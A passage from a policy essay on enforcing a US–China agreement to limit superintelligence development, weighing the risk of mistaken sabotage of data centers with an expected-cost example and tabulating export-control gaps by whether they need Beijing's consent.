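The proposal addresses the weakness of the other penalties, since sabotage could stop a training run before it finished, and it could work against either power. The main objection is that governments might attack by mistake. Nobody has agreed on what a bid for superintelligence looks like from outside, whereas a missile launch is hard to misread. To illustrate the danger with invented numbers, suppose a government rates the harm of letting a real bid succeed at 100 and the harm of attacking an innocent data center at 10. Let *p* be the probability that the bid is real.

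- Expected cost of waiting: 100*p*.
- Expected cost of attacking: 10(1 − *p*).
- The two are equal when *p* = 10 ÷ 110, or about 9%.

A government that attacked at that level of suspicion would hit an innocent data center about ten times out of eleven. A government that feared superintelligence more would attack on less evidence. Inspections would make such mistakes less likely, so a country that feared sabotage might admit inspectors to protect its own data centers. Sabotage would also do little against a project that nobody had found, or a finished model with copies in several places.

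### What the law can fix without Beijing

Governments outside China could close several of these gaps by themselves. Others would remain however many laws Congress passed.

| Obstacle | Who could remove it | Does it need Chinese consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese customers renting chips abroad | Congress, with host governments checking customers' identities | No |
| Looser allied rules on chipmaking equipment | Allied governments, or Washington through the foreign direct product rule | No |
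| Resale through third countries | Governments of those countries | No |
| Untracked older chips outside China | Governments that require owners to register them | No |
| Counting chips that China makes or already has | Beijing | Yes |
| Inspecting data centers in China | Beijing | Yes |
| A penalty that both powers accept in advance | Washington and Beijing together | Yes |

The first four changes would mostly strengthen export controls. They would also make a treaty easier to enforce in third countries, where a company might otherwise train a forbidden model on rented chips. But they would not give anyone a legal way to act against a violation in the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute. Congress could make it a crime to break an agreed limit, and prosecutors could then charge a company that did so. If the American government itself broke the limit, China would have only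 much the same options that Washington has against China: trade retaliation, sabotage or leaving the agreement.
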